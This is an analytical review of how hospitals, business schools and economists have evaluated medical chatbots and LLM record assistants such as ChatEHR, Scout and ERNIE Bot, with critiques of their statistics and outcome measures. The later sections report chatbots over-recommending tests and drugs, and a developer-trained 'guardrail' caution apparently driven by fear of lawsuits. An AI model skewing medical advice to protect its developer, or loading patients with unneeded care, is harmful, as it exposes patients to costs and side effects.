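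This method can count a true statement as a hallucination if the search misses the right passage in a very long record, and it can pass a false one if Gemini misreads the passage. Shah and colleagues reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and found that many concerned the order of events, numbers, or who had done what. But they don't report how often clinicians agreed with Gemini's verdicts. They did check the software used to pick out requests for summaries. Two clinicians agreed with it 69.5% of the time on average, so some of the 719 may not have been summaries.

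About half of the summaries contained at most one unsupported statement, so the other half averaged more than three and a half. If the sample was typical, ChatEHR wrote around 7,000 summaries in those twelve weeks, and they contained about 17,000 unsupported statements.

The number of inaccuracies that could have hurt someone matters more than the total, since naming the wrong author of a note and giving the wrong dose of a drug each count as one. The researchers prompted Gemini to rate the worst harm each summary could cause if a clinician used it unedited, from 1 (none) to 5 (death), but the report doesn't include the results.

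The report also gives no error rate for doctors doing the same task. Doctors who summarise ten years of notes in a hurry will make mistakes too, and those who don't have time to read the notes will miss things. Shah and colleagues describe a biopsy that pathologists could not identify after almost 70 stains. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital in the patient's record, which led to a definite answer. The case shows that the tool can help with a diagnosis, but a single success from a pilot user doesn't show how often it does.

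For the automations, Stanford asks clinicians whether they agree with what the software flagged. They agreed that 81% of the patients it suggested for hospice were, or might become, suitable for a consultation. Of the patients they confirmed, 20% were referred to inpatient hospice. These figures come from actual care, which is an advantage over tests on written cases, but they cover only patients the software flagged, so they don't measure how many suitable patients it missed.

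### Scout and the Belgian assistant

Duke University's health system in North Carolina has a similar tool called Scout, which links each statement in its answers to a source in the patient's record. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks in 11 months. Two-thirds of the users started in the last 29 days of that period, after Duke opened Scout to 8,306 clinicians' accounts in July 2026. Yeh and colleagues report a 21.2-fold increase in new users per day, which mainly reflects the wider access, since most of those clinicians could not use Scout before.

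Their figures on continued use of Scout are more informative. Of the 342 users they could follow for long enough, 46% used it in the sixth month after starting. These early users had agreed to take part in research, and clinicians who joined at the general launch may be less keen.

Duke had also run a randomised trial before the launch, in which Scout shortened the time clinicians needed for a task by 37.6%. Because of that earlier trial, the later paper could concentrate on adoption. Yeh and colleagues state that they did not establish any effect on safety, quality of care, revenue or the health system's costs.

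*Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, describes an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. Two of the three belong to a management research institute. In a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, 18 used the assistant daily and five stopped using it after trying it. The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months.

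Griot and colleagues did not measure clinical outcomes or time savings because that would have required a controlled study, which is a reasonable choice for a first test. Yet in their summary for general readers, they conclude that language models "can be safely integrated into real hospital systems", even though most of the evidence they offer is about how the tool was used rather than whether it caused harm.

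The organisations learn about errors from users' ratings. In the pilot, physicians rated 47 of the 815 answers they could rate, giving 25 a thumbs-up and 22 a thumbs-down. Even a thumbs-up is hard to interpret. One physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer but commented that the assistant had not accurately transcribed the details of a patient's eye surgery. After the hospital-wide launch, users rated fewer than 1% of answers.

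Physicians asked for summaries in 142 of the pilot's conversations and reported one hallucination, a mention of palliative care that was not in the notes but was true. At Stanford's rate, 142 summaries would have contained about 100 hallucinations. The two hospitals used different models and records, so the hallucination rates could really have differed to some extent. But most of the gap is probably due to how errors were counted, because Stanford searched for them while Saint-Luc relied on busy physicians to report them. Griot and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that hospitals check random samples of conversations.

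None of the four organisations reported on patients' health, the fifth level of the outcome ladder. The table shows what they measured and which comparison would have made the results easier to interpret.

| Tool | Levels of the outcome ladder | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Included Health's assistant | Opinion (patient experience), work done (referrals to staff), quality of decisions (accuracy and routing), harm (only risks visible in the chat) | Replies by human staff, graded blind, and later care in the half without the assistant |
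| ChatEHR | Use, opinion (ratings), work done (partly assumed), quality of decisions (errors in summaries, agreement with flagged cases) | Summaries by doctors, and the work of clinicians who did not yet have the tool |
| Scout | Use, opinion (a survey of 100 users), near misses found in testing | Clinicians without Scout during the same months |
| Saint-Luc's assistant | Use, opinion (ratings) | Physicians in the same specialties without the assistant |

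Some of these comparisons would have been easy to make. During Stanford's pilot, word of mouth produced a waiting list for ChatEHR, and the people on it would have been a fair comparison group because they wanted the tool just as the users did. Duke gave specialties access to Scout in stages, which would also have allowed a comparison. A chain of clinics in Kenya did compare clinicians with and without a similar assistant. Collecting the same log data for people who don't have the tool yet takes relatively little work, but someone has to plan it before everyone gets access.

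### Which pilots reach print

A hospital that drops a disappointing chatbot has little reason to publish an article about it. Pilots, unlike trials, are not normally registered, so nobody can count the ones that went unreported.

Selective publication can distort the published record even if every article is accurate. Suppose 40 organisations each review 100 answers from an assistant that answers 90% of questions correctly. By luck alone, some will find 85% and others 95%. If only the organisations with the best quarter of results publish, the published average will be about 94%. A reader who adopts one of these assistants should then expect 10% of its answers to be wrong, rather than the 6% the articles suggest.

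Authors also have a stake in the result. Two of the *NEJM Catalyst* article's six authors are Ami Parekh, Included Health's chief health officer, and Ankoor Shah, its vice president of clinical excellence. Both recommend the company's approach in its press release. A finding that the assistant was unsafe would have damaged the company's business and reflected badly on its executives.

Hospitals that build tools for their own use have less money at risk, but they have reputations to protect. Stanford's team writes that its strategy makes Stanford a "national exemplar" and could become a "competitive moat". At Duke, all 11 authors are affiliated with the institute that built Scout, runs it and paid for the study. Yeh and colleagues declare that the institutional sponsor had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Because the authors work for the sponsor, it is hard to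 know what this statement means, though it would be informative in a university trial funded by a drug company.

An organisation can overstate the benefits of its own tool without being dishonest. Evaluating a tool involves many small judgements, such as which answers count as accurate, which users count as active and how many minutes a query saves. Someone who has spent eighteen months building the tool and likes using it may naturally guess that a query saves ten minutes, while an outsider might guess three or insist on timing it. When most of these judgements favour the tool, the overall result can be far too favourable even if each one looks reasonable.

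The same organisations also published unfavourable results. Stanford reports that in an early test of shift summaries for nurses, only one in eight was usable. Saint-Luc published all 47 ratings from its pilot, including the complaint that one answer came in Spanish. Included Health's figures show that its classifier misroutes one question in five. These self-evaluations are therefore not just publicity. A failure that an organisation reports about its own product is more believable than a success, because the organisation had good reason to leave the failure out.

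### What only insiders can supply

Outside researchers would find it almost impossible to obtain some of the most useful material in these reports. In April 2026, while testing a Scout task that drafts discharge summaries, clinicians at Duke noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added up the doses wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke changed the task so that it copied medication details word for word and did not calculate doses.

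The team caught the fault before clinicians used that task in care, so it was a near miss, and no affected text entered a patient's chart. But Duke later added the same rule to the instructions that govern all of Scout, which hundreds of clinicians were already using for other tasks. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a complete record of incidents, so they can't establish whether Scout had been giving those clinicians wrong doses too.

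Insiders also know what a tool costs to run, and cost can change how it works. At Duke, the median cost of a Scout task was $1.51 when it searched a patient's whole record and $0.13 when it covered only the last 30 days. Duke therefore removed the shortcut for searching the entire record and introduced a two-year window. Users can still search further back by entering dates, but some presumably won't, and may miss an important diagnosis that is more than two years old. Anyone comparing Scout's accuracy in early and late 2026 would need to know about this change, which would not show in the language model's name or version.

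Saint-Luc, by contrast, bought a server for $400,000 so that patient data would stay in the hospital. Other projects share the server, and Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital using a smaller model could spend under $50,000. Saint-Luc declared the assistant to the Belgian authorities as a medical device developed for its own use, in the second-lowest of Europe's four main risk classes. Its ethics committee classified the project as a "practice study", so the hospital could use this medical device in care without a formal trial protocol and without having to test whether it helped patients.

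Duke's account of governance is specific enough to criticise, which is unusual in a management article. Scout's users had saved 752 prompts for reuse by August 2026. Anyone may use their own prompt if they check each result. To share it with a few colleagues, they must test it on at least five patients and show that more than 85% of its answers are accurate, complete and relevant. Wider use requires at least 30 test runs and a central review, and only two prompts had been approved for the whole health system.

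With five patients, "more than 85%" means that all five answers must pass, because four out of five is only 80%. A prompt that fails on one patient in five would still meet this threshold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Yeh and colleagues concede that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. Because they published the thresholds, another hospital can do this calculation and require 20 patients instead.

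## Surveys, vignette experiments and simulated patients

Duke could test its prompts on real records because it owned them, but business school researchers rarely have a hospital to work with. Many ask people what they think of a tool, show them a short written story about a doctor (a vignette), or train actors to play patients. These methods are cheap and allow easy randomisation, which the hospitals' own reports mostly lacked. But in many of these studies, nobody checks whether the medical advice is right.

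### How intention became an outcome

Newcastle University's *unified theory of acceptance and use of technology* cites market research suggesting that fewer than 30% of software adoptions by organisations bring the expected return. Information systems researchers have spent decades trying to predict who will use a new system.

*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) measured the two beliefs behind the technology acceptance model, that a system is useful and that it is easy to use. Davis wrote six statements for each belief and tested them on 152 users of four programs. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.85 with how much people predicted they would use the software, and 0.63 with how much they said they already used it. The correlations for ease of use were 0.59 and 0.45.

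Rival models followed, and *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) merged eight of them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). UTAUT renames usefulness and ease of use "performance expectancy" and "effort expectancy", and adds social influence, which is whether people who matter to the user think they should use the system. These three beliefs predict intention. Intention and practical support, such as having the necessary resources and someone to ask for help, predict use. Age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary change the strength of these links.

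Venkatesh and colleagues measured intention with three statements, in which people say that they intend, predict and plan to use the system in the coming months. In a typical study, respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the researcher combines the ratings into a score. The researcher then checks that the answers to the statements agree with one another (reliability) and estimates how strongly each belief predicts the score. Reliability for intention was at least 0.90 out of 1, but that isn't hard to achieve with three statements that mean nearly the same thing. High reliability shows that people answer consistently, but they may still not use the system as they say they will.

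A researcher can follow all these steps without anyone consulting a chatbot. The researcher might then conclude that "trust increases adoption", even though all the data come from one questionnaire and people who like a product tend to rate it highly on everything.

Some researchers base strong recommendations on such evidence. Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed satisfaction with conversational agents at Chinese hospitals at a single point in time, and recommended that public hospitals "actively deploy" them in outpatient departments. Patient satisfaction is a reason to keep a service running, but a single satisfaction survey can't establish that the agents caused the satisfaction or show whether their advice was safe.

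### Trust in the AI and respect for the doctor who uses it

Chen and Lu (2026), in *Do Mildly Ill Patients Really Need an Offline Doctor?*, asked whether people who trust an AI diagnosis want less in-person care. They examined three design features: how intelligent the AI is, how well it explains its diagnosis, and whether it considers what is unique about the patient. They also distinguished cognition-based trust, which comes from judging the system competent, from affect-based trust, which comes from feeling safe in its care.

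The first study was a field experiment with 676 people who had mild illnesses. The three features affected cognition-based and affect-based trust differently. Both kinds of trust reduced demand for in-person care, but cognition-based trust had the stronger effect. Among people with more medical fear, however, cognition-based trust made less difference and affect-based trust made more. Making the AI look competent may therefore reduce in-person visits by fearful patients less than a hospital expects.

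The 205 critically ill people in the second study also came to trust a well-designed system, but this did not significantly reduce their reliance on in-person care. Chen and Lu conclude that AI diagnosis can't substitute for doctors in this group. That would be reassuring if true, since a critically ill person who stays at home could die. But the null result is weaker evidence than it may seem. A simple correlation of 0.1, for instance, would be statistically significant in a sample of 676 but not in one of 205.

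The outcome itself is a bigger problem. Chen and Lu treat lower demand for doctors as a way to relieve a shortage. It probably is when a patient has a cold, but it is dangerous when a patient's supposed indigestion is really a heart problem. Both patients would count equally towards the benefit, because trust and demand can be the same whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

Doctors also have to consider their reputations, partly because colleagues refer patients to them. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore to read one of three versions of a vignette about a physician who assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug. The physician used no generative AI, used it as the main tool for the decision, or used it to verify the decision.

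| Average rating of the physician | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's healthcare experience (1 to 5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

These differences are large. The gap in clinical skills between the first and last columns is about one and a half standard deviations, and describing the AI as a check closed a little over half of it. The ratings fell even though the physician recommended the same drug in every version. The skills score is the average of two questions, one of them about how appropriate the recommendation was. Such a large drop in the average would be hard to explain unless clinicians also thought less of an identical recommendation.

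It is less clear that the clinicians objected to AI in particular. The physician in the comparison version consulted nothing, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who seek any kind of advice look less competent. A fourth version, in which the physician phoned a specialist, would have helped separate a reaction to AI from a reaction to seeking advice. The clinicians who answered may also have been unusual, since the invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 and another 123 people started the survey without finishing it.

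In an August 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues, clinicians rated generative AI's usefulness for accuracy at 4.30 on average, on a scale whose midpoint is 4. They rated a version customised for Johns Hopkins at 4.96. Yang and colleagues conclude that clinicians "clearly perceive" generative AI as beneficial for decisions, but 4.30 looks more like mild approval. Attitudes may have softened since the survey. Chen and Cui (2025) found in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* that patients preferred doctors who worked without AI, but the preference was weaker among people who used AI more often.

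### What the 53% productivity gain measured

In design science, a branch of information systems, researchers build something and then show that it is useful. Wang, Zhao and Sun's *Customizing Large Language Models for Business Context* (2023) is an early example that uses a language model. They trained an open model on records of real online consultations and on medical questions and answers, choosing some of the examples for professionalism, clear explanation and emotional support. They tested their method in medicine but also recommend it for customer support, legal assistance and sales.

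They first compared 1,000 consultations each from their "LLM-doctor", the untuned base model and human doctors. Medical professionals rated the transcripts for accuracy from 0 to 100, with averages of 74 for the LLM-doctor, 63 for the base model and 76 for the doctors. The satisfaction scores came from consumers who read the transcripts and imagined being the patients. The LLM-doctor asked for more information before giving advice in 95% of consultations, compared with 6% for the base model. Training therefore largely corrected the tendency to answer too soon, which the Dartmouth researchers also saw in unadapted models.

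The best-known figure in the paper, a 53.16% gain in doctors' productivity, comes from a separate laboratory experiment with five doctors. Research assistants played patients, using profiles that GPT-4 generated from old consultation records. Each doctor held text consultations without drafts, with drafts from the LLM-doctor, and with drafts from the base model. Wang and colleagues counted only the doctor's time, not the patient's.

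| Doctor | Minutes alone | Minutes with LLM-doctor | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 | 5.0 | 67% |
| 2 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 70% |
| 3 | 10.7 | 2.9 | 73% |
| 4 | 9.4 | 6.8 | 28% |
| 5 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 28% |

The 53.16% is the average of the five percentages in the last column. With so few doctors and such different results, a conventional 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 82%. Calling this reduction in time "productivity" is also confusing, because a doctor who needs 53% less time per patient can see more than twice as many patients.

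The same research assistant presented the same case to the same doctor all three times. By the second consultation the doctor would have already known the case, and could have gone faster without any help. Wang and colleagues don't report the order of the three conditions, so readers can't tell which one this favoured. Repetition probably isn't the whole explanation, because the base model saved only 19% on the same cases. But if the LLM-doctor usually came last, some of its advantage over the base model would be due to practice.

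The experiment also did not establish whether the faster consultations were any good. Doctors could have saved time because the drafts were better or because they checked them less, and sending an unread draft to an actor carried little risk. This may partly explain why drafting tools have saved so little time by comparison in live inboxes. The results from five doctors in a laboratory were enough to justify a proper test of the idea.

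### Simulated patients and the audit of ERNIE Bot

A simulated patient is a healthy person trained to present the same illness in the same way at every consultation. Researchers had used simulated patients to test human doctors for years before ChatGPT came out in 2022. *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used simulated patients to test ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot from Baidu. The study also appeared as a discussion paper from IZA, a labour economics institute.

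Si and colleagues had two people learn patient scripts for asthma and unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The pair opened a new chat each time, described the main symptom, answered the chatbot's questions from the script, and then asked for a diagnosis. The researchers compared the chatbot's advice with Chinese clinical guidelines.

*Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians* (2026), a larger study of the same two illnesses, uses detailed scripts. The asthma patient has been wheezing and coughing on and off for two years, and gets worse in cold air and at night. The correct diagnosis is asthma, not respiratory infection. Inhaled steroids are a correct treatment, while antibiotics such as erythromycin are listed as unnecessary or harmful.

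ERNIE Bot had 384 of these consultations between December 2023 and April 2024. In February 2025, Si and colleagues added 40 visits to primary care doctors in the city of Luohe and 40 consultations with each of two newer chatbots.

| Share of consultations with | ERNIE Bot | Doctors | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 25.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| A correct drug | 94.3% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
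| An unnecessary test | 91.9% | 35.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| An inappropriate drug | 57.8% | 20.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| *Average number of drugs* | 4.1 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The chatbots were much better than the doctors at diagnosing the illness, but much more likely to recommend care the patient didn't need. They sometimes recommended antibiotics or an expensive CT scan for the asthma patient, according to *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit.

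Much of this pattern follows from the scoring. A consultation counted as correct if at least one diagnosis or drug was correct, and as inappropriate if at least one drug was inappropriate. Recommending four drugs therefore makes both results more likely than prescribing less than one per visit, as the doctors did. A doctor who sent the angina patient straight to hospital without a prescription would get no credit for a correct drug, though the referral may be the right decision.

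Si and colleagues checked for this by counting only the first diagnosis and the first drug. ERNIE Bot's scores fell to 55.5% for diagnoses and 86.2% for drugs. They describe the drop across the chatbots as slight, although ERNIE Bot's diagnosis score fell by 22 points. It still did far better than the doctors. They also found that the proportion of tests and drugs that were unnecessary was about the same for chatbots and doctors, so the chatbots mainly recommended more of everything. Patients would have to pay for four drugs and put up with their side effects.

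Using healthy actors as patients also weakens the comparison with doctors. In the larger study, which includes 248 visits to doctors in Henan province, the doctors diagnosed angina correctly 56.5% of the time and asthma only 4.8% of the time. Listening to the patient's chest is an essential item on the asthma checklist, but a doctor who does so hears healthy lungs, while a chatbot has only the description of wheezing. The physical examination, normally an advantage of seeing a doctor, could therefore count against the doctors. It is hard to say how much it misled them, because real asthma patients can also sound normal between attacks.

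Si and colleagues also varied six facts about the patient, including age, sex, wealth and insurance. Each fact had two options, which made 64 combinations, and each combination came up three times for each illness. Because everything else in the script stayed the same, the researchers could attribute differences in treatment to these facts. ERNIE Bot recommended an average of 4.45 drugs to wealthier patients and 3.73 to poorer ones. It also diagnosed 82.3% of 65-year-olds correctly and 72.4% of 55-year-olds. Six facts and eight outcomes make 48 comparisons, of which two or three would look significant by chance alone. After a correction for this, the difference in drugs by wealth (p < 0.001) would remain significant, but the difference in diagnosis by age (p = 0.021) would not.

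Despite these problems, simulated patients provide evidence that surveys can't about the quality of decisions. The researchers wrote the illness into the script, so they knew the right answer before the consultation. A real patient can judge whether an explanation was clear or the doctor was kind, but usually can't tell whether the diagnosis was correct. Yang and colleagues kept the doctor's decision the same to isolate how using AI affected reputation, so their experiment could not have detected a bad decision.

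Studies with simulated patients can't measure effects on health, because the patients aren't ill and don't take the drugs. They also cover few illnesses. The 384 consultations give a precise estimate of how ERNIE Bot handled two scripts, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle a rash or a confused patient who forgets to mention chest pain. Writing more scripts would partly solve this problem.

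Business school researchers have begun to use language models as simulated patients. Burtch and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, registered an experiment in which AI-driven patients consult between 288 and 960 real doctors online. Some patients mention a diagnosis suggested by AI, some mention one from a friend of a friend, and the rest mention neither. Including the friend's suggestion can separate doctors' reactions to AI from their reactions to outside advice in general, a comparison the Johns Hopkins experiment lacked. The main outcome includes whether the doctor's diagnosis and plan match the correct ones. The researchers registered the experiment on 5 January 2026, more than six weeks after it started, so the registration gives less protection against a change of outcome than one made in advance.

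### Does it matter what people intend?

In the acceptance researchers' own data, intention was an incomplete guide to behaviour. UTAUT explained 69% of the variation in people's intentions (100% would mean predicting every score exactly), but only 47% of the variation in use. The 69% depends on combining three rounds of data and allowing the effects to vary with age, gender, experience and voluntariness. Without those interactions, the figure for intention was 27%.

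Researchers have long known that self-reports are a weak measure of use. In the 1990s, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* replaced self-reported use of an email system with a measure of actual use. Hospitals can measure actual use from their software logs, and field experiments can measure adoption in real patient care. The gap between intention and use may well be wider for medical chatbots than for email, because someone calmly filling in a questionnaire has to guess what they would do if they had chest pain at night.

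Research on trust is useful because a safe and accurate chatbot cannot help patients who refuse to use it. The Johns Hopkins results suggest that doctors may have reason to avoid AI, or hide their use of it, even when it would improve their decisions. If so, finding out what puts people off is as necessary as improving the software. There is also some evidence that people have sensible priorities. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes an experiment in which American adults chose between medical AI systems with different features, and accuracy mattered most to them.

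The reply holds for a tool already shown to be safe. In an experiment like the Michigan one, researchers can describe how well each system performs, but a person using a chatbot at home has to infer its accuracy from how it sounds. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and 1,000 people consult it. If half of them follow its advice, 450 follow good advice and 50 follow bad advice. If a friendlier design persuades everyone, 900 follow good advice and 100 follow bad advice. A trust questionnaire would show a clear improvement, but whether patients are better off depends on what happens to the extra 50 who follow bad advice.

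It would be more useful to know whether people trust the chatbot more when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers could test this with invented cases by giving some participants correct advice and others incorrect advice, then counting how many in each group follow it. A related study of primary care physicians in China, listed on the website Syfrah, varies an AI system's explanations and how it fits into the physicians' work, and measures both their intention to adopt it and the accuracy of their diagnoses. If researchers measured only intention, they could end up recommending a feature that makes physicians keener on the system without making their diagnoses more accurate.

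## Field experiments by business schools and economists

Field experiments remove some of this uncertainty because researchers record what people do instead of asking what they intend to do. But researchers still have to choose what to record. In one large experiment on a Chinese medical platform, they mostly recorded whether doctors clicked on a suggestion. In another, at a hospital in Sichuan, they tracked the prescriptions and tests patients received.

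### Who clicked on the suggestions

On the platform, hospital doctors answer patients' questions by text in their free time. Patients first describe their symptoms on a form and often leave out something important, so the doctor usually begins by asking for more information. In November 2021, the platform introduced an assistant that suggested this opening message. The doctor could send, edit or ignore it.

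Hou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Adoption of AI Assistant*, randomly assigned 680 doctors to four groups of 170. Two groups had a "smart" assistant, trained on past consultations, that fitted its questions to the patient's complaint. The other two had an assistant that sent every patient the same paragraph, asking when the illness began, what the symptoms were and what might have triggered them. The platform announced the assistant to one group of each kind and told the other two groups nothing. This 2×2 design let the researchers estimate the effect of smartness, the effect of the announcement, and whether the effect of one depended on the other.

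The paper appeared in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* with "generative AI" and "chatbot" among its keywords, but the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release. The smart assistant made one suggestion per consultation and couldn't hold a conversation. The experiment's results show how doctors respond to computer-written suggestions, and apply to LLM clinical assistants only by analogy.

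Over two weeks and 34,055 consultations, 87.6% of the doctors with the smart assistant adopted it, compared with 46.8% of those with the fixed text. Adopting meant using a suggestion at least once, so a single click out of curiosity was enough, and the average doctor had 58 consultations in which to make one. Hou and colleagues therefore also calculated how often doctors used the suggestions after the first time, counting anyone who never used them as zero. The averages were 49% for the smart assistant and 16% for the fixed text.

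Hospital studies often count drafts instead of people, and their figures look far worse. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them. All 75 could have counted as adopters under the platform's definition. The software also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so counting the people who ever used a draft would have missed most of the wasted work.

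The platform's announcement raised adoption of the fixed text from 27% to 67% and made almost no difference to adoption of the smart assistant. Hou and colleagues call this an effect of transparency and suggest that it supports policymakers who want companies to disclose their use of AI. But the announcement also advertised the new feature, with an explanation of its purpose and an invitation to use it, while doctors in the other groups just found a suggested message on their screens. An experiment on disclosure would need a group whose doctors heard about the feature without learning how it produced its suggestions.

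Doctors also rated the fixed text higher when the platform had announced it, although the wording was identical. They rated its accuracy 3.60 out of 5 with the announcement and 3.13 without it (p = 0.07), and its usefulness 3.88 and 3.26. A company that relied on such ratings could mistake the effect of an announcement for an improvement in its tool.

None of the main results concerned patients. The platform already scored its doctors on service and reply speed, and Hou and colleagues used those scores to check that the groups were alike at the start. They did not report whether the scores changed, even though the assistant was supposed to make doctors' replies more efficient. They also did not compare the information that patients supplied or the diagnoses that followed. Their advice that platforms should make assistants smarter is well supported if the aim is to get doctors to use them.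 The experiment measured only the first two levels of the outcome ladder, use and opinion.

### Putting 97 doctors back into the analysis

Hou and colleagues analysed 583 of the 680 doctors. They dropped 90 who answered no patients during the two weeks and seven who answered patients but never opened the announcement. An intention-to-treat analysis would have kept all 680 in their randomly assigned groups. The paper gives enough figures to redo the calculation with all 680, counting every dropped doctor as a non-adopter.

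| Group | Doctors analysed | Adopters | Adoption among those analysed | Adoption among all 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart, not announced | 152 | 132 | 86.8% | 77.6% |
| Fixed text, not announced | 143 | 39 | 27.3% | 22.9% |
| Smart, announced | 147 | 130 | 88.4% | 76.5% |
| Fixed text, announced | 141 | 94 | 66.7% | 55.3% |

All the rates fall, but the pattern stays the same. The smart assistant's lead shrinks from 60 percentage points to 55 without an announcement, and from 22 to 21 with one.

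Dropping the 90 inactive doctors probably did little harm. Doctors who saw no patients never saw a suggestion, and those without an announcement could not have known that the assistant existed, so it can't have been their reason for staying away. Consistent with this, the groups with and without an announcement each lost 45 inactive doctors. The groups with an announcement also lost the seven. The published rates are reasonable estimates of what working doctors do, while the rates for all 170 are closer to what a platform would get if it offered the assistant to every registered doctor.

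Excluding the seven doctors who didn't open the announcement is a more serious problem in principle. Doctors who ignore announcements are probably less interested in new features than average. The researchers could identify and remove them only in the groups that received the announcement, so equally uninterested doctors stayed in the other groups. That makes the announcement look more effective than it was.

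The seven dropped doctors are too few to matter much. Even if all of them had been in the group with the announced fixed text and none had used it, adoption there would be 94 out of 148, or 63.5%, still far above 27.3%. If the researchers had dropped 50 doctors for the same reason, the effect of the announcement would be much less certain.

The results on timing have a larger flaw of the same kind. Hou and colleagues measured how long doctors took to start using the assistant. Without an announcement, the averages were 23.5 hours for the smart version and 55.5 hours for the fixed text. Only adopters have a time of first use, so this comparison covers 132 of 152 doctors in the first group and 39 of 143 in the second. Those 39 may be unusual in many ways, and randomisation no longer makes the two groups comparable. Counting how many doctors in each group had adopted the assistant by each day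 is safer, and Hou and colleagues plot this in an online appendix. For the smart assistant, the group with an announcement was ahead early on, but the difference later disappeared.

### A chatbot before a hospital visit

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a real medical chatbot at a large public hospital in Sichuan. Patients in China usually book a specialist directly, without seeing a family doctor first, and a visit at this hospital lasts about nine minutes. The experiment tested what happens when patients can consult the chatbot beforehand. The research team, mostly economists, worked with the hospital and the startup that supplied the chatbot.

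The experiment ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025 and randomised both doctors and bookings. Of the 179 doctors, 117 were in the exposed group. A random half of the online bookings with these doctors came with a link to the chatbot. Patients of the other 62 doctors never got a link. The analysis covers 11,666 completed visits to the exposed doctors and 6,010 to the others. The researchers did not tell the doctors about the experiment, but most chatbot users who answered a survey said they had mentioned the chatbot to their doctor.

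Randomising doctors as well as patients helps with a problem that affects many trials of clinical tools. If doctors learned from patients who had used the chatbot and changed how they treated everyone, the control patients' care would change too, and the comparison would understate the chatbot's effect. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this, since patients without a link received similar care from both groups of doctors. But patients had used the chatbot before only about one in twelve visits to exposed doctors, and doctors may behave differently once most of their patients arrive with AI advice.

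Most patients who opened the chatbot described their symptoms and asked what was wrong. They rarely mentioned drugs or tests, but the chatbot brought up each in nearly 60% of its replies. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. Chen and colleagues call this advice "directional", and doctors' decisions moved in the same direction.

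| Share of visits with | Average | Effect of offering the chatbot (percentage points) | Estimated effect of using it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −26.7 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −12.9 |
| An antibiotic | 13% | −1.5 | −8.9 |
| A diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16.1 |
| A return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7.0 |

The third column is an intention-to-treat result, and only 17.1% of those with a link used it. The last column estimates what happened to the users. If the link changed nothing for people who ignored it, the whole effect must come from the 17%, so

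effect of using the chatbot = effect of offering it / share who used it = −4.6 / 0.17 ≈ −27 points

Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. It is better than comparing users with non-users, who in this case were older and less often employed. But it applies only to people who would take up such an offer, and any error in the estimated effect of the offer becomes almost six times as large in the estimated effect of use.

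The two main results are solid. The fall in prescriptions is more than seven times its standard error, and the rise in tests is more than three times its own. Chen and colleagues randomised visits rather than patients, so a patient with several appointments could have the chatbot for one and not for the next. When they kept only each patient's first visit, prescriptions still fell, by 3.7 points, and tests still rose, by 3.6. The reductions in antibiotics and return visits were smaller and no longer statistically significant.

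The estimated effects on users are less convincing when examined closely. The chatbot mentioned traditional Chinese medicine in only 11% of its replies, and about four in five conversations had only one question and answer, so warnings about Chinese medicine could hardly have stopped 13% of users from getting it. The true effect may be smaller, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 21 percentage points. General caution about drugs may also have made patients warier of Chinese medicine.

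The results fit the idea that patients repeat the chatbot's advice and some doctors go along with it. Chen and colleagues asked the doctors afterwards how helpful they found medical knowledge that patients pick up elsewhere. The chatbot raised testing by about 9 points among doctors who found such knowledge very helpful, and by less than 1 point among the rest.

Chen and colleagues think the advice leans this way because developers fear being sued over drugs but not over unnecessary tests. OpenAI's published guidelines do list protection from legal harm among their aims. The researchers call the resulting caution a guardrail, meaning a habit that developers train into the model rather than a separate filter like Included Health's. They also gave the patients' opening messages to six other models. When these models mentioned tests, all six recommended them without caution at least 92% of the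 time, but for drugs the figure ranged from 10% to 56%. Every developer has the same medical evidence, so such large differences between models probably reflect design choices.

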